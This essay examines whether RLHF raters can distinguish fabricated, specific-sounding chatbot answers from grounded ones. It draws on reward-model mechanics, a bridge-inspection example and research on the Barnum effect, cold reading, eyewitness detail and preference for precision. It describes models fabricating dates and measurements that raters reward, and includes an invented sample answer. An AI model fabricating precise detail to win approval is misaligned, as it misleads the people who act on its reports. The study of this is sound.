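# Can human raters tell specific-sounding fabrication from grounded answers?

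## What raters judge and what makes an answer grounded

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from very large amounts of text and then go through further training that shapes how they answer people. In part of this training, companies pay people, called raters, to mark which of a model's answers are better, and then adjust the model to produce more answers like those. This works when raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. It is less clear what happens when an answer contains details they have no way to check. Language models regularly produce dates, measurements, section numbers and quotations that look researched but have no source, which researchers usually call hallucination.

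Suppose an engineer at a county highways office asks a chatbot what the latest inspection found wrong with a bridge's piers. In section 4 of the report, the inspector recorded a 3 mm crack at pier 2 and no other defect in the piers. Here are four answers the chatbot might give:

- **The 3 mm answer:** "The inspector found a 3 mm crack at pier 2, recorded in section 4."
- **The cracking answer:** "The inspector found cracking in one of the piers."
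- **The 7 mm answer:** "The inspector found a 7 mm crack at pier 3, logged on 14 March."
- **The wear answer:** "The piers show some wear in keeping with their age, and their condition should be monitored."

The 3 mm answer and the cracking answer are both based on section 4. The 7 mm answer is made up. The wear answer would fit almost any bridge report, and a model could produce it without reading this one. Anyone with the report can tell the four apart in a minute, but raters often have to choose without it.

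### From a choice to a trained model

Training on such choices is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised February 2026), Lambert calls it an important tool for deploying the latest systems. The classic description is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which explains how OpenAI turned its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in three steps.

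First, contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts (a prompt is whatever the user types), and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, each with a winner and a loser. OpenAI used these pairs, called preference data, to train a second network, the reward model. It takes in a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how highly raters would judge that answer. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts for which OpenAI had collected no human judgments. The reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgments.

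The link between choices and scores is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Lambert derives the formula in two steps in *Lecture 2* of the course that goes with the textbook. The first step gives each answer a positive strength p and lets A win with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). The second writes each strength as e^r and divides top and bottom by e^r(A), which leaves the formula above. Only the gap between the two scores affects the odds that a rater picks one answer over the other, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. Equal scores mean an even chance. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Lambert calls the model "a useful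 approximation, not a law of nature".

Training uses the formula in reverse to find scores that make the recorded choices likely. For each pair, the algorithm computes a penalty, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the reward model scores the chosen answer two points higher than the rejected one, the penalty is about 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer two points lower, the penalty is about 2.13 and the correction is much larger.

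This procedure doesn't require the winning answer to be right. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, another chapter of the book, that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternatives on the screen, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong. Suppose that 73 of 100 raters who have never seen the inspection report prefer the 7 mm answer to the cracking answer. The reward model will learn to score the 7 mm answer about one point higher. It would learn the same gap from 100 raters who had read the report and split the same way, because the data don't record how raters made their choices.

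The last step then pushes on whatever the reward model has learned. Lambert writes its goal as

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

that is, the average score of the model's answers y to prompts x, minus a penalty that grows as the model π drifts from the version it started as, π_ref. The constant β sets how heavy the penalty is. It restrains the model from chasing the score into strange territory, but it is a penalty on change and contains no term for truth.

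A single score also combines many kinds of judgment. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists ways real preferences break the assumptions behind a single reward: they drift during labelling, depend on framing, and have many dimensions "squashed into one number". The recorded choice is the same whether a rater picked an answer because it was accurate or because it sounded precise. InstructGPT's raters could also give a yes-or-no label for hallucination when they evaluated answers, but the reward model's training formula used only the comparisons.

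Agreement between raters is limited evidence that they are right. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that reward models predicted about 70% of the choices made by raters whose judgments were not in the training data. Both figures measure consistency, and raters who all lack the inspection report can agree completely and still be wrong.

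### What the rater has to go on

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes an OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors review real ChatGPT conversations. They read the user's prompt, sometimes with a summary of the user's earlier chats above it. They then summarise what they think the user wants, and rate and critique a set of answers. The instructions specify "helpful and accurate assistance" in a clear and suitably warm style. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

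If the engineer pasted the inspection report into the chat, the rater can see it too. If the engineer only asked about it, the rater has the four answers, some general knowledge and perhaps a web search, which is unlikely to turn up an internal county document. The second situation was probably the more common one for factual questions in the InstructGPT data. Open questions made up 12.4% of the prompts used for the reward model, and questions about a supplied text made up 2.6%. (Nearly half the prompts asked for a piece of writing, where there is often no source to check.)

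Some projects do give raters evidence. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* described a task from the time of Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, in which workers received a question, the model's answer and some target sentences with their sources. Google warned in its instructions that answers often misrepresented the evidence or added to it. But workers sometimes had as little as three minutes, enough to look up one finding but not to check a page of them.

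Time pressure seems to be widespread, though the best figures come from an interested party. AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers in 2025 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Among those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half said this was often too short for accurate work. 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. They were recruited through social media and worker networks, and included search raters and content writers as well as people who judge chatbots, so the percentages shouldn't be generalised to all raters. Raters may also lack expertise in the subjects they judge. Google's contractors on Gemini, Bard's successor, long had instructions to skip prompts that required knowledge they didn't have, but Android Authority covered a report that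 put this safeguard in doubt.

Raters' effort also varies. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, that the rules forbid them to use AI in the work, and that some were fired for doing so. Another contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. This single account doesn't show how common the practice is.

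According to Lambert, the core intuition behind preference data is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. That is surely right for a poem, but the advantage mostly disappears for the bridge question, even for a careful rater. With the report open, finding the crack takes about as long as checking someone else's account of it, and without the report a rater can do neither.

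An overseer, meaning someone who must decide whether to accept or act on what a deployed model says or reports, is in a different position from a rater. In the example, the overseer is the engineer, who may have to close a lane. The engineer knows why the question came up, whereas Ouyang and colleagues conceded that their raters, who had not written the prompts, might misread what the user wanted. The engineer can probably get the report and has a reason to check it, since a mistake would have serious consequences. If the model is an agent, which carries out tasks by itself, there may also be a log of what it did. However, the engineer usually sees only one answer, and asked the chatbot precisely to avoid reading the report. An overseer who wrongly accepts the 7 mm answer sends a crew to the wrong pier, but when raters wrongly prefer it, their choices go into the reward model and can affect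 answers to questions unrelated to bridges.

### Truth, support and detail

A claim is grounded when it is supported by a source that someone can name and check, such as a document, a log or a measurement. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a test in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. The system must supply a passage P along with its statement s, and an ordinary reader must be willing to affirm the sentence "According to P, s". Their example is a short biography of George Harrison that gives his birth date, February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The claim that he was 25 when the album came out passes because readers can work out his age from the two dates, even though the passage doesn't state it. Readers also need to fill in the context first, since they can't check "he was 25 years old" until they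 know who "he" is and which moment the answer refers to. The cracking answer passes this test on the basis of section 4, just as the 3 mm answer does.

The test does not cover whether the source is right, which Rashkin and colleagues leave to separate measures of source quality. An answer can therefore be true without support from the source, or supported but false. Suppose the model adds that a bearing at pier 4 has corroded. The bearing has in fact corroded, but no inspector has looked at it and no document mentions it, so the claim is true but ungrounded. Now suppose the inspector miscounted the piers, and the 3 mm crack is really at pier 1. The 3 mm answer is then false but still fully grounded, because it reports section 4 faithfully. This second error is less harmful to the engineer than it might seem, because anyone who checks section 4 against pier 2 itself will find the mistake and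 know which document to correct.

A fabrication is a false or unsupported claim that the model states as fact without having a source for it. The claim about the corroded bearing is a fabrication whether or not it is true. Surveys of hallucination define their terms a little differently. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, separate output that contradicts a source from output that adds to it, and note that the additions are often accurate. In their example, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and then adds that she "completed the manuscript in 1797", which may well be true but isn't in the reference text. They reserve the phrase "factual fabrication" for claims that nobody can verify against the real world. That would exclude the 7 mm answer, which anyone with the report can easily verify, so the broader definition above is better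 suited to the question about raters.

Specificity is how much a claim rules out, so a claim that fits fewer cases is more specific. Of a hundred inspection reports on similar bridges, perhaps one records a 7 mm crack at pier 3, thirty mention a cracked pier, and 95 would fit the claim that the piers show wear. (The numbers are made up, but it is safe to assume their order.) Assertiveness is only how confident the wording sounds. "There may be a crack of about 7 mm at pier 3" is specific and hesitant, while "the piers undoubtedly show wear" is general and assertive. Neither quality shows whether a source exists.

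Raters have decent reasons to like specific answers. In a sample comparison from Lambert's course, two answers explain why the sky is blue. The preferred one names Rayleigh scattering and describes how air molecules scatter short wavelengths more than long ones, while the rejected one ends with "it's basically just physics". The detail is correct, and it is what makes the answer better. People who know a subject tend to write with detail, so readers learn to treat detail as a sign of knowledge. But a rater who had never heard of Rayleigh scattering would see much the same contrast if the name and the mechanism were invented.

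### Two ways to fail

The 7 mm answer and the wear answer are both bad, for nearly opposite reasons. A model that wrote the 7 mm answer without opening the report would be wrong about 99 times in the imagined hundred, and the error goes unnoticed only because nobody checks section 4, where it would be obvious each time. The wear answer would be acceptable 95 times in the hundred. Even after reading section 4, the engineer would have no firm ground for calling it false. It would also pass the "According to P" test with most reports, since most inspectors record some wear. But it tells the engineer nothing they couldn't have guessed before asking. It is like what psychologists call Barnum statements, remarks general enough to fit almost anyone that people nevertheless take as descriptions of themselves.

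So a remedy for the 7 mm answer does little about the wear answer. Raters who have the report, and time to read it, can catch the 7 mm answer. The wear answer would still pass unless they noticed how much more the model could have said from the report. Instructions about detail don't solve the problem either, because raters without the report have almost no way to tell the 3 mm answer from the 7 mm answer. If they mark down every detail they can't confirm, they penalise both and the wear answer gains. If they reward detail, both gain.

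## Why general statements feel specific and detailed ones feel true

Psychologists have studied statements like the wear answer since the 1940s, mostly by giving people descriptions of their own personalities. The best-known experiment is reported in Forer's *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). Forer had the 39 students in his introductory psychology class fill in a questionnaire about hobbies, reading, ambitions and the like. A week later he gave each student a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were all identical, and Forer had taken most of the 13 statements from a newsstand astrology book. He handed them out on the day of a quiz, when he could seat the students two places apart without arousing suspicion.

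The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics on a scale from 0 to 5, and the mean was 4.3. Sixteen students gave it a 5, and only five gave it less than a 4. Afterwards Forer read out the first statement and asked who had found something similar in their own sketch. Every hand went up, and the class burst out laughing.

Forer also had the students mark each statement as true, false or uncertain, and they were more critical here than in their overall ratings. They accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements on average. Of the 39 students, 38 agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. Only two students accepted all 13 statements, so at least 14 of the 16 who gave the sketch a perfect score had doubts about some part of it. Their ratings of the questionnaire had even less to do with the evidence.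 One student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, yet gave the questionnaire a 4. Forer concluded that overall ratings mislead more than judgments of single statements. For anyone designing a rating task, this may be more useful than the sketch's famous average rating of 4.3.

People's later accounts of their own judgment are also a poor check on it. Three weeks after the experiment, Forer asked the 32 students who were present to write down from memory their ratings of the sketch. Eight students who had given it a 5 remembered a lower rating, and no student remembered a higher rating than they had given.

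*Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (Gonthier and Thomassin, 2024) also reports the effect, in a much larger group. The study had 2,269 psychology undergraduates take a short fake test online before their first course on psychological testing. 85% rated the test's effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% said they would be willing to use it as psychologists.

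Forer gave nobody a real profile, so his experiment shows that people approve of general statements but doesn't test whether those statements can compete with accurate ones. In *Cold Reading*, Hyman (1977) recounts a 1955 experiment by Sundberg in which 44 students chose between a fake sketch and one that psychologists had written from their test results. The fake got 26 votes. Hyman takes this to show that a fake can beat the real thing, but guessing would have given it about 22 votes, so it is safer to conclude that the students couldn't tell the two apart.

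### What makes a general statement feel personal

Researchers named this the Barnum effect, after the circus owner P. T. Barnum, who liked to have a little something for everybody. In *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, Dickson and Kelly (1985) reviewed the experiments that followed Forer's and rejected the common explanation that people are simply gullible. People accept many of these statements because the statements are true of nearly everyone and because they have nothing else to compare them with. Hardly anyone would accept a statement that fits very few people, such as "You have two eyes, one brown and one grey."

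Forer's explanation was that nearly everyone has nearly every trait to some degree, and people differ in how much of it they have. "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" leaves out the amount, so it can't distinguish one student from another. The wear answer also leaves out the amount. All piers wear, and an inspection is supposed to establish how much.

Readers also fill in details that the wording leaves out. Some Barnum statements are vague, and others cover opposite cases, such as being cheerful in general but low at times. A reader who thinks of last Tuesday's bad mood has supplied the specific detail, and may later credit the sketch with it. An engineer who already suspects pier 2 could do the same when reading "some wear in keeping with their age".

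People also accept a description more readily when it flatters them. When Sundberg compared the descriptions that students accepted most and least readily, the most accepted had five times as many favourable statements as unfavourable ones, and the least accepted had twice as many. Most later experiments that varied favourability directly also found that people preferred favourable sketches. It is hard to tell how much of this preference is vanity because, as Dickson and Kelly note, making a statement more favourable also changes how many people it is true of.

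People also tend to rate a sketch more highly when they are told it was written for them. In experiments by C. R. Snyder and his colleagues, which Hyman summarises, people gave a sketch between 3 and 4 out of 5 when it was presented as generally true of people, and about 4.5 when it was presented as written "for you, personally". In a related experiment, people rated a supposed horoscope at 3.2 if they thought it applied to everyone and at 3.76 if they had first given the astrologer their month and year of birth, although the information they gave had no influence on the text. Not every study found a significant effect of the label, but most results were in the same direction.

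To find the best mixture of statements for a sketch, Hyman and his students collected statements that at least 80% of Harvard students endorsed as true of themselves. They asked other students which of these seemed desirable and which seemed true of only a few people. The most acceptable sketches were about three-quarters desirable statements that seemed particular and one-quarter undesirable statements that seemed common. Even the statements that seemed particular had been endorsed by at least 80% of students, so a statement can feel specific and still rule out few people.

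### Cold reading

Fortune tellers combine these methods with observation. Cold reading, in Hyman's account, is a way to persuade a stranger that the reader knows all about them. The reader starts from a few safe assumptions: people are more alike than different, the same events cause most of their problems, and clients usually want to talk about love, money or health. The reader narrows the possibilities by observing the client's clothes, hands and speech, then tries a general remark and develops or drops it depending on the client's reaction. By this stage many clients have begun to explain their situation, and the reader later rephrases it and tells it back to them.

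Hyman describes a woman who visited a reader in the 1930s wearing a wedding band, expensive jewellery, a cheap black dress and a brand of shoes then advertised for people with foot trouble. The reader inferred that her husband had died recently and left her without money, and that she now had a job that kept her on her feet. He guessed that another man had proposed and that she felt guilty about accepting so soon. All of this was right. The reading was specific and based on what she was wearing, but she didn't realize she had given him that evidence.

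Clients are poor judges of where the information in a reading came from. Hyman once watched a tea-leaf reading in which the client did about three-quarters of the talking. Afterwards she insisted that she hadn't said a word, and praised the reader for knowing what she had told him. Hyman had also been fooled as a reader. He read palms as a teenager and came to believe in it, until a colleague suggested telling clients the opposite of what their lines indicated. Clients responded just as well to those readings.

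In an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, people described a serious personal problem and then put yes-or-no questions to a counsellor in the next room, who answered from a list of random numbers. The typical participant was sure that the counsellor had understood the problem and was giving sound advice. Hyman groups this with Joseph Weizenbaum's early computer program Doctor, which imitated a psychotherapist mainly by turning the user's sentences into questions. Hyman calls the program a primitive cold reader. He doesn't think people who respond this way are stupid, because understanding any sentence requires the listener to fill in context, and a listener who does this well will also find meaning in a reply that has none.

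### Accurate, but of whom?

Forer suspected that people think a general description is specific to them because they don't notice that it fits everyone else. Several studies in Dickson and Kelly's review support him. Ziv and Nevenhaus (1972) and Hampson (1978) asked people to rate how well a sketch described them and how well it described people in general. Participants rated it as truer of themselves. Psychologists call this the illusion of uniqueness.

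Greene objected in 1977 that the researchers in these studies had never asked about uniqueness. When he asked his students whether the sketch described them as unique people, they said it did not, although they said it was accurate. They also recognised that it would suit their classmates equally well. In 1984 Harris and Greene gave students a real profile from a standard personality test, a false profile made by inverting their scores, and a Barnum sketch. The students rated the Barnum sketch the most accurate and the least individual of the three.

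These results are compatible, because someone can believe that a description is "truer of me than of most people" while denying that it is "true of me alone". Dickson and Kelly also suggest that the direct question may prompt people to notice a difference they would otherwise have missed. An experiment by Hyman in the 1950s supports this suggestion. He gave students the same fake sketch, telling half of them that it came from an astrologer and half that it came from a new Harvard personality test. The groups agreed about the individual statements, but the personality-test group rated the sketch as a whole higher. In conversation, the astrology group remarked that the statements would fit anyone, while the others thought they had received a highly accurate portrait of themselves. Students could evidently recognise general statements when they had a reason to be suspicious.

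For rating tasks, the uniqueness question is useful because raters can answer it without a source. A rater without the inspection report can't say whether the piers show wear, but can say whether the sentence would suit most other bridges. However, the students in Harris and Greene's study found even the inverted profile more individual than the Barnum sketch. Raters who judged only whether an answer was particular to this bridge would likewise score the 7 mm answer very highly.

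Expertise sometimes seems to help people discount general statements. In a 1976 study by Schroeder and Lesyk, first-year psychology students saw no difference in information value or usefulness between a real sketch and a Barnum one, while clinical psychology students rated the real sketch significantly higher on both. Greene likewise found that final-year psychology majors gave Barnum sketches lower ratings than less advanced students did. But Stagner reported in 1958 that personnel managers accepted such sketches as readily as college students, even though judging people was part of their job. Knowing what an informative test result looks like may matter more than general experience with the subject, but with so few studies, this is only a guess.

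### Why irrelevant detail can win an argument

The 7 mm answer would fit almost no other bridge. It appeals instead because of what the detail seems to reveal about whoever supplied it. Some of the clearest evidence for this comes from experiments on eyewitness testimony.

In *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?*, Bell describes an experiment he published with Elizabeth Loftus in 1989. College students read a summary of a criminal case in which two eyewitnesses disagreed. The prosecution's witness identified the defendant, and the defence's witness said the culprit was someone else. In one version, the defence's witness recalled that the culprit had dropped "a few store items". In another, the items were a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi. The items had no bearing on the case, but when the prosecution's witness admitted that she couldn't remember them, the rate of guilty verdicts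 was 47% with the vague version and 6% with the detailed one.

The detail had no statistically significant effect if nobody asked the prosecution's witness about the items. The students seem to have reasoned that a witness who remembered the sweets would also remember the face, and that one who had forgotten the sweets might not. Bell and Loftus (1988), in *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments*, had already found that people gave this reason for their verdicts. In one of their cases, about a car that hit a pedestrian, how people divided the blame depended on which side's witness gave more detail. Heath, Grannemann and colleagues, in *Effects of detail in eyewitness testimony on decisions by mock jurors*, gave 283 people conflicting testimony with typical details, unusual ones or none. Either kind of detail improved a witness's standing when the opposing witness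 gave none.

It may be wrong to infer that a witness who remembers the sweets also remembers the face. Bell cites a 1981 study by Wells and Leippe in which people who correctly identified a culprit remembered peripheral details less accurately than those who picked the wrong person. Detail also doesn't always persuade. In four studies that Bell and Jones published in 1994, minor details had no statistically significant effect on how honest people seemed. The 6% and 47% come from a set-up that favoured finding an effect, since one witness had the detail and the other had to admit to lacking it.

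That set-up closely resembles a comparison between two chatbot answers. Suppose one answer says that the model has no access to the inspection report, and the other gives the 7 mm crack at pier 3. In the honest answer, the model is like the prosecution's witness, admitting that it doesn't know what the other answer describes.

### More detail, less probability

Whatever detail does for credibility, it can only lower the probability that a claim is true. For any two statements A and B,

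P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

because the second factor can't be more than 1. Let A be "a pier is cracked" and B be "the crack is 7 mm wide and at pier 3". In the imagined hundred inspection reports, 30 mention a cracked pier and one of those has a 7 mm crack at pier 3, so the probability falls from 0.30 to 0.30 × 1/30 = 0.01. The 7 mm answer also gives a date. If inspectors are equally likely to log a crack on any of 250 working days, 14 March takes the probability down to 0.00004, or one in 25,000.

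The conjunction fallacy is judging a statement to be more probable when detail is added to it. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's example, Linda is a fictional woman described as outspoken and concerned about discrimination. Most people judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. The added detail made the claim less likely, but it matched the description and so made a better story. Gerd Gigerenzer and others have disputed how serious an error this is. People may take "probable" to mean "plausible", and far fewer make the mistake when asked how many of a hundred such women are bank tellers.

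The Linda problem explains only part of the appeal of the 7 mm answer. People expect an inspector to find something like a crack in a pier, so that detail fits, as feminism fits Linda's description. But 14 March fits no better than 15 March. The date suggests that someone looked it up, and a reader who infers this is not necessarily making a mistake about probability. The formula applies to claims taken by themselves, whereas the reader also knows that somebody chose to make this one.

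Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the engineer asks 200 colleagues, half of whom have read the report. Of those who have, 80 give a measurement. Of those who haven't, only five do, because most people would be embarrassed to invent one. So 80 of the 85 answers with a measurement rest on the report, and the engineer would be right to trust such an answer 94% of the time. Now suppose the 200 answers come from a model that has opened the report in half the cases but gives a measurement 80% of the time either way. Only 80 of the 160 answers with a measurement rest on the report. The engineer's rule of thumb is now worthless, because it depended on uninformed people keeping their answers vague.

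### What readers will give up for a precise answer

Readers may prefer a precise answer even when they know it is wrong. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) asked people to compare estimates of differing precision. In one example, which they retell in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997), the estimates for the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987 were 140 to 150 and 50 to 300. The researchers told people that the right number was 159, which only the wide estimate contained, but 90% still said the narrow one was better.

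Yaniv and Foster explain this as a trade between accuracy and informativeness. They measure inaccuracy by dividing the size of the error by the precision that the estimate claims:

normalised error = |t − m| / g

where t is the true value, m is the middle of the estimate and g is its width. For 140 to 150, the error is 159 − 145 = 14 and the width is 10, which gives 1.4. For 50 to 300, it is 16 / 250, or about 0.06. The wide estimate is better on this measure, but it tells the reader so little that it loses overall. The measure also penalises false precision. An estimate of 120 to 140 has a normalised error of about 1.5, while 130 to 132, which is slightly closer in the middle, has one of 14.

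This preference is sensible for near misses. Someone who plans for 145 delegations when 159 arrive will need a few more chairs, but a range of "50 to 300" is too wide to plan with. The philosopher Mandelkern and a co-author argue that people who guess too narrowly are often balancing informativeness against accuracy, which can be reasonable, rather than being overconfident. But the 7 mm answer names the wrong pier, so it isn't a near miss.

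People who answer questions make the same trade. In the 1997 experiments, Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for ranges that they were 95% sure contained the right answer. The ranges contained it 43% of the time, and the typical person would have had to make them 17 times wider to reach 95%. But when another group could choose how finely to answer, the error was more than ten times the stated width in only 1.8% of answers. Someone who named a decade might well have been wrong by a decade, but was very unlikely to have been wrong by a century. Readers therefore have some reason to treat a person's precision as a rough guide to how large the error is likely to be. This may not hold for a model, which can produce "7 mm" as easily as "some wear".

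Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) studied people who knew too little to give answers that were both confident and informative. They could make their answers as broad as they liked, but often gave more precise ones than their own confidence justified. When "don't know" was an option, some used it to avoid choosing between a vague answer and one they weren't confident in. A chatbot that answers "I can't find the report" avoids the same choice, provided that raters don't mark it down.

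Yaniv and Foster also note that a listener can tell at once whether an estimate is informative, but usually learns whether it is accurate only later, if at all. Forecasters therefore get credit for precision before they face the consequences of their mistakes. A rater who scores the bridge answer and moves on to the next task never finds out whether it was accurate.

### Confidence before and after a mistake

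Assertiveness has a similar effect. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had college students evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser's probabilities matched the outcomes reasonably well, while the other's were more extreme than the outcomes justified. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and two of them showed that confidence made an adviser seem more knowledgeable. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic.

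Confidence can make a source less credible once people learn of its errors. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) presented two witnesses to a car accident, one more confident than the other. According to The Psychologist, people at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the less confident one more credible. In a follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) found that whom people believed depended on calibration, meaning whether a witness was confident when right and hesitant when wrong, rather than on confidence or accuracy alone.

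These findings conflict less than they seem to. In the accident experiments, the researchers told people plainly that the witnesses had made a mistake. To see that one financial adviser was overconfident, students had to compare a series of probabilities with a series of outcomes, which takes more effort. Some people also discount confidence without catching an error. According to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, reflective thinkers regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation seems to justify certainty. So not everyone prefers confident sources, but those sources are least likely to lose credibility when nobody checks their claims.

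### From personality sketches to model answers

The personality experiments differ from rating in an important way, because people who read a sketch of themselves already know the facts about themselves. Dickson and Kelly cite evidence that people often have no trouble telling true from false when the feedback is specific. Marks and Kammann, however, found that some students accepted specific but inaccurate descriptions, though they didn't rate them highly. People can reject "one brown eye and one grey" because they know what their own eyes look like, but a rater without the inspection report has no comparable way to check an answer.

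The experiments on jurors are closer to the rating task, because mock jurors, like raters, must choose between two competing accounts without access to the events. However, the participants judged one case from a short summary, whereas raters may compare answers all day and could become more suspicious with practice, or just faster. The witness studies also suggest that raters who catch one confident error in an answer will discount the rest of it, so a single checkable mistake would be useful to them if they have the means to find it.

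Flattery and the "for you" label matter more when people ask a chatbot about themselves than when a rater has a question about a bridge, where they probably matter little. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024) tested this with 238 people, who answered questionnaires about astrology and personality and played a simulated investment game. They then read predictions about their own future investing. These supposedly came from astrology, personality psychology and an AI system that had analysed their play, but all were fictitious. Half the participants received pleasant predictions and half received unpleasant ones.

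In Lee's study, people who received pleasant predictions rated them as significantly more valid, personalised, reliable and useful than those who received unpleasant ones. People who believed the astrological and personality-based predictions also tended to believe the AI's. Positive attitudes to AI and belief in the paranormal made a significant difference, but a reflective style of thinking did not. Lee varied how pleasant the predictions were but didn't test whether specific predictions were more convincing than general ones, or whether people could tell a fictitious prediction from a real analysis. In the older experiments that Dickson and Kelly review, presenting a sketch as the work of a computer made no reliable difference to its ratings. People's existing views of AI may therefore matter more than whether the text is presented as a machine's work.

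Some people now use chatbots as fortune tellers. In *Divination by Prompt*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 23,000 posts and comments about the practice on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, and interviewed 32 users and professional diviners. Among commenters who took a clear position, more thought that the readings worked than thought they didn't, which isn't surprising because the researchers had searched for posts about using the chatbot DeepSeek in this way. People often called a reading accurate because it matched their life so far or because a later event seemed to confirm it.

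These users also do part of the cold reader's work. They share and refine prompts, and other research that Li and colleagues cite describes people who add background and reword their questions until they get a reading they like. Users type in information that a fortune teller would have to draw out of a client, and the model can then repeat it as correct, specific detail. Some users test the readings by asking again or trying another model. That may expose an invented detail if the next answer contains a different one, but a reading general enough to fit anyone will pass every time.

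## How to test whether raters can tell the difference

High ratings don't show that people can recognise a good answer, because someone who approves of everything also gives high ratings. Forer never gave his students a sketch that was plainly wrong for them, so we can't know whether they would have scored it lower. A better test needs right and wrong texts that look alike, and a tester who knows which is which. Psychologists and critics of astrology worked out most of this design decades before anyone rated chatbots.

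### Inverted profiles and reversed horoscopes

One way to make a wrong text is to reverse the claims in a right one. Greene and colleagues did this in 1979 with the California Psychological Inventory (CPI), a questionnaire that scores people on 18 traits such as dominance. According to Dickson and Kelly, students tried to pick out their own profile when the alternative had their scores reversed. Both profiles had the same format and number of claims, so students could tell them apart only by their content. Final-year and graduate students reliably chose their own profile, but second-year students didn't.

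In a follow-up experiment, second-year students chose the right CPI profile more often than chance would predict, and they were even better at recognising their aptitude test results. Their success rate on the CPI was not significantly different from that of the earlier group, which had only 17 students and was too small to show the effect. If each student chose between two profiles, at least 13 of the 17 had to be right before luck became an unlikely explanation. A group with a true success rate of 65% would reach 13 less than a quarter of the time. Greene and colleagues suspected that small samples also explained why earlier studies had found that inexperienced students couldn't tell real profiles from fake ones.

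Geoffrey Dean, an Australian researcher, did something similar with horoscopes. According to Fraknoi (2010), in a guide for the Astronomical Society of the Pacific, Dean replaced phrases in 22 people's astrological readings with their opposites. The subjects said the readings applied to them 95% of the time, as often as people who received the correct phrases. Dean and Kelly, in *Artifacts in reasoning*, compare this with Hyman's experience of reading palms backwards.

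Dean's result counts against astrologers, but it doesn't show whether their clients could recognise the truth about themselves. Perhaps they couldn't, or perhaps the original readings were no truer than their opposites. Someone testing raters can avoid this ambiguity by first checking that the grounded answers really are grounded.

### Carlson's astrology test

*Double-Blind Test of Astrology* (Carlson, 1983), published in Nature in 1985 as *A double-blind test of astrology*, describes a more elaborate experiment. Carlson gave astrologers a volunteer's birth chart and asked them to choose the best match from three CPI profiles, one from the volunteer and two from people drawn at random. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and the astrologers who advised Carlson predicted a success rate of at least half. The astrologers chose correctly 40 times out of 116, or 34%.

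Much of the paper is about ways the right answer could leak. Random five-digit codes replaced the volunteers' names, and Carlson's scientific adviser kept the list, so neither Carlson nor the astrologers knew who was who. The CPI profiles had separate codes, because a volunteer might otherwise have noticed the same number on two documents. Before he analysed any data, Carlson also fixed his methods and how large an effect he would count.

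In another part of the experiment, volunteers tried to pick their own astrological reading out of three. The astrologers had typed the readings under standard headings, within set lengths, and without mentioning star signs or anyone's age. Volunteers chose their own reading 34% of the time, but Carlson drew no conclusion from this because they also did no better than chance at picking out their own profile from the CPI, an established personality test. People who can't recognise their own test results might not recognise their horoscope even if it were accurate.

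Carlson also had a control group. Each member saw the same three readings as a volunteer with the same star sign, and none of the readings was about the control member. Yet 45% of the control group chose the volunteer's reading. Carlson attributed this to chance, and it fell just short of the threshold he had set. But if the volunteers had scored 45% and there had been no control group, astrologers could have claimed a success. Some texts may be more appealing than others, and testing them on people they don't describe can measure that difference.

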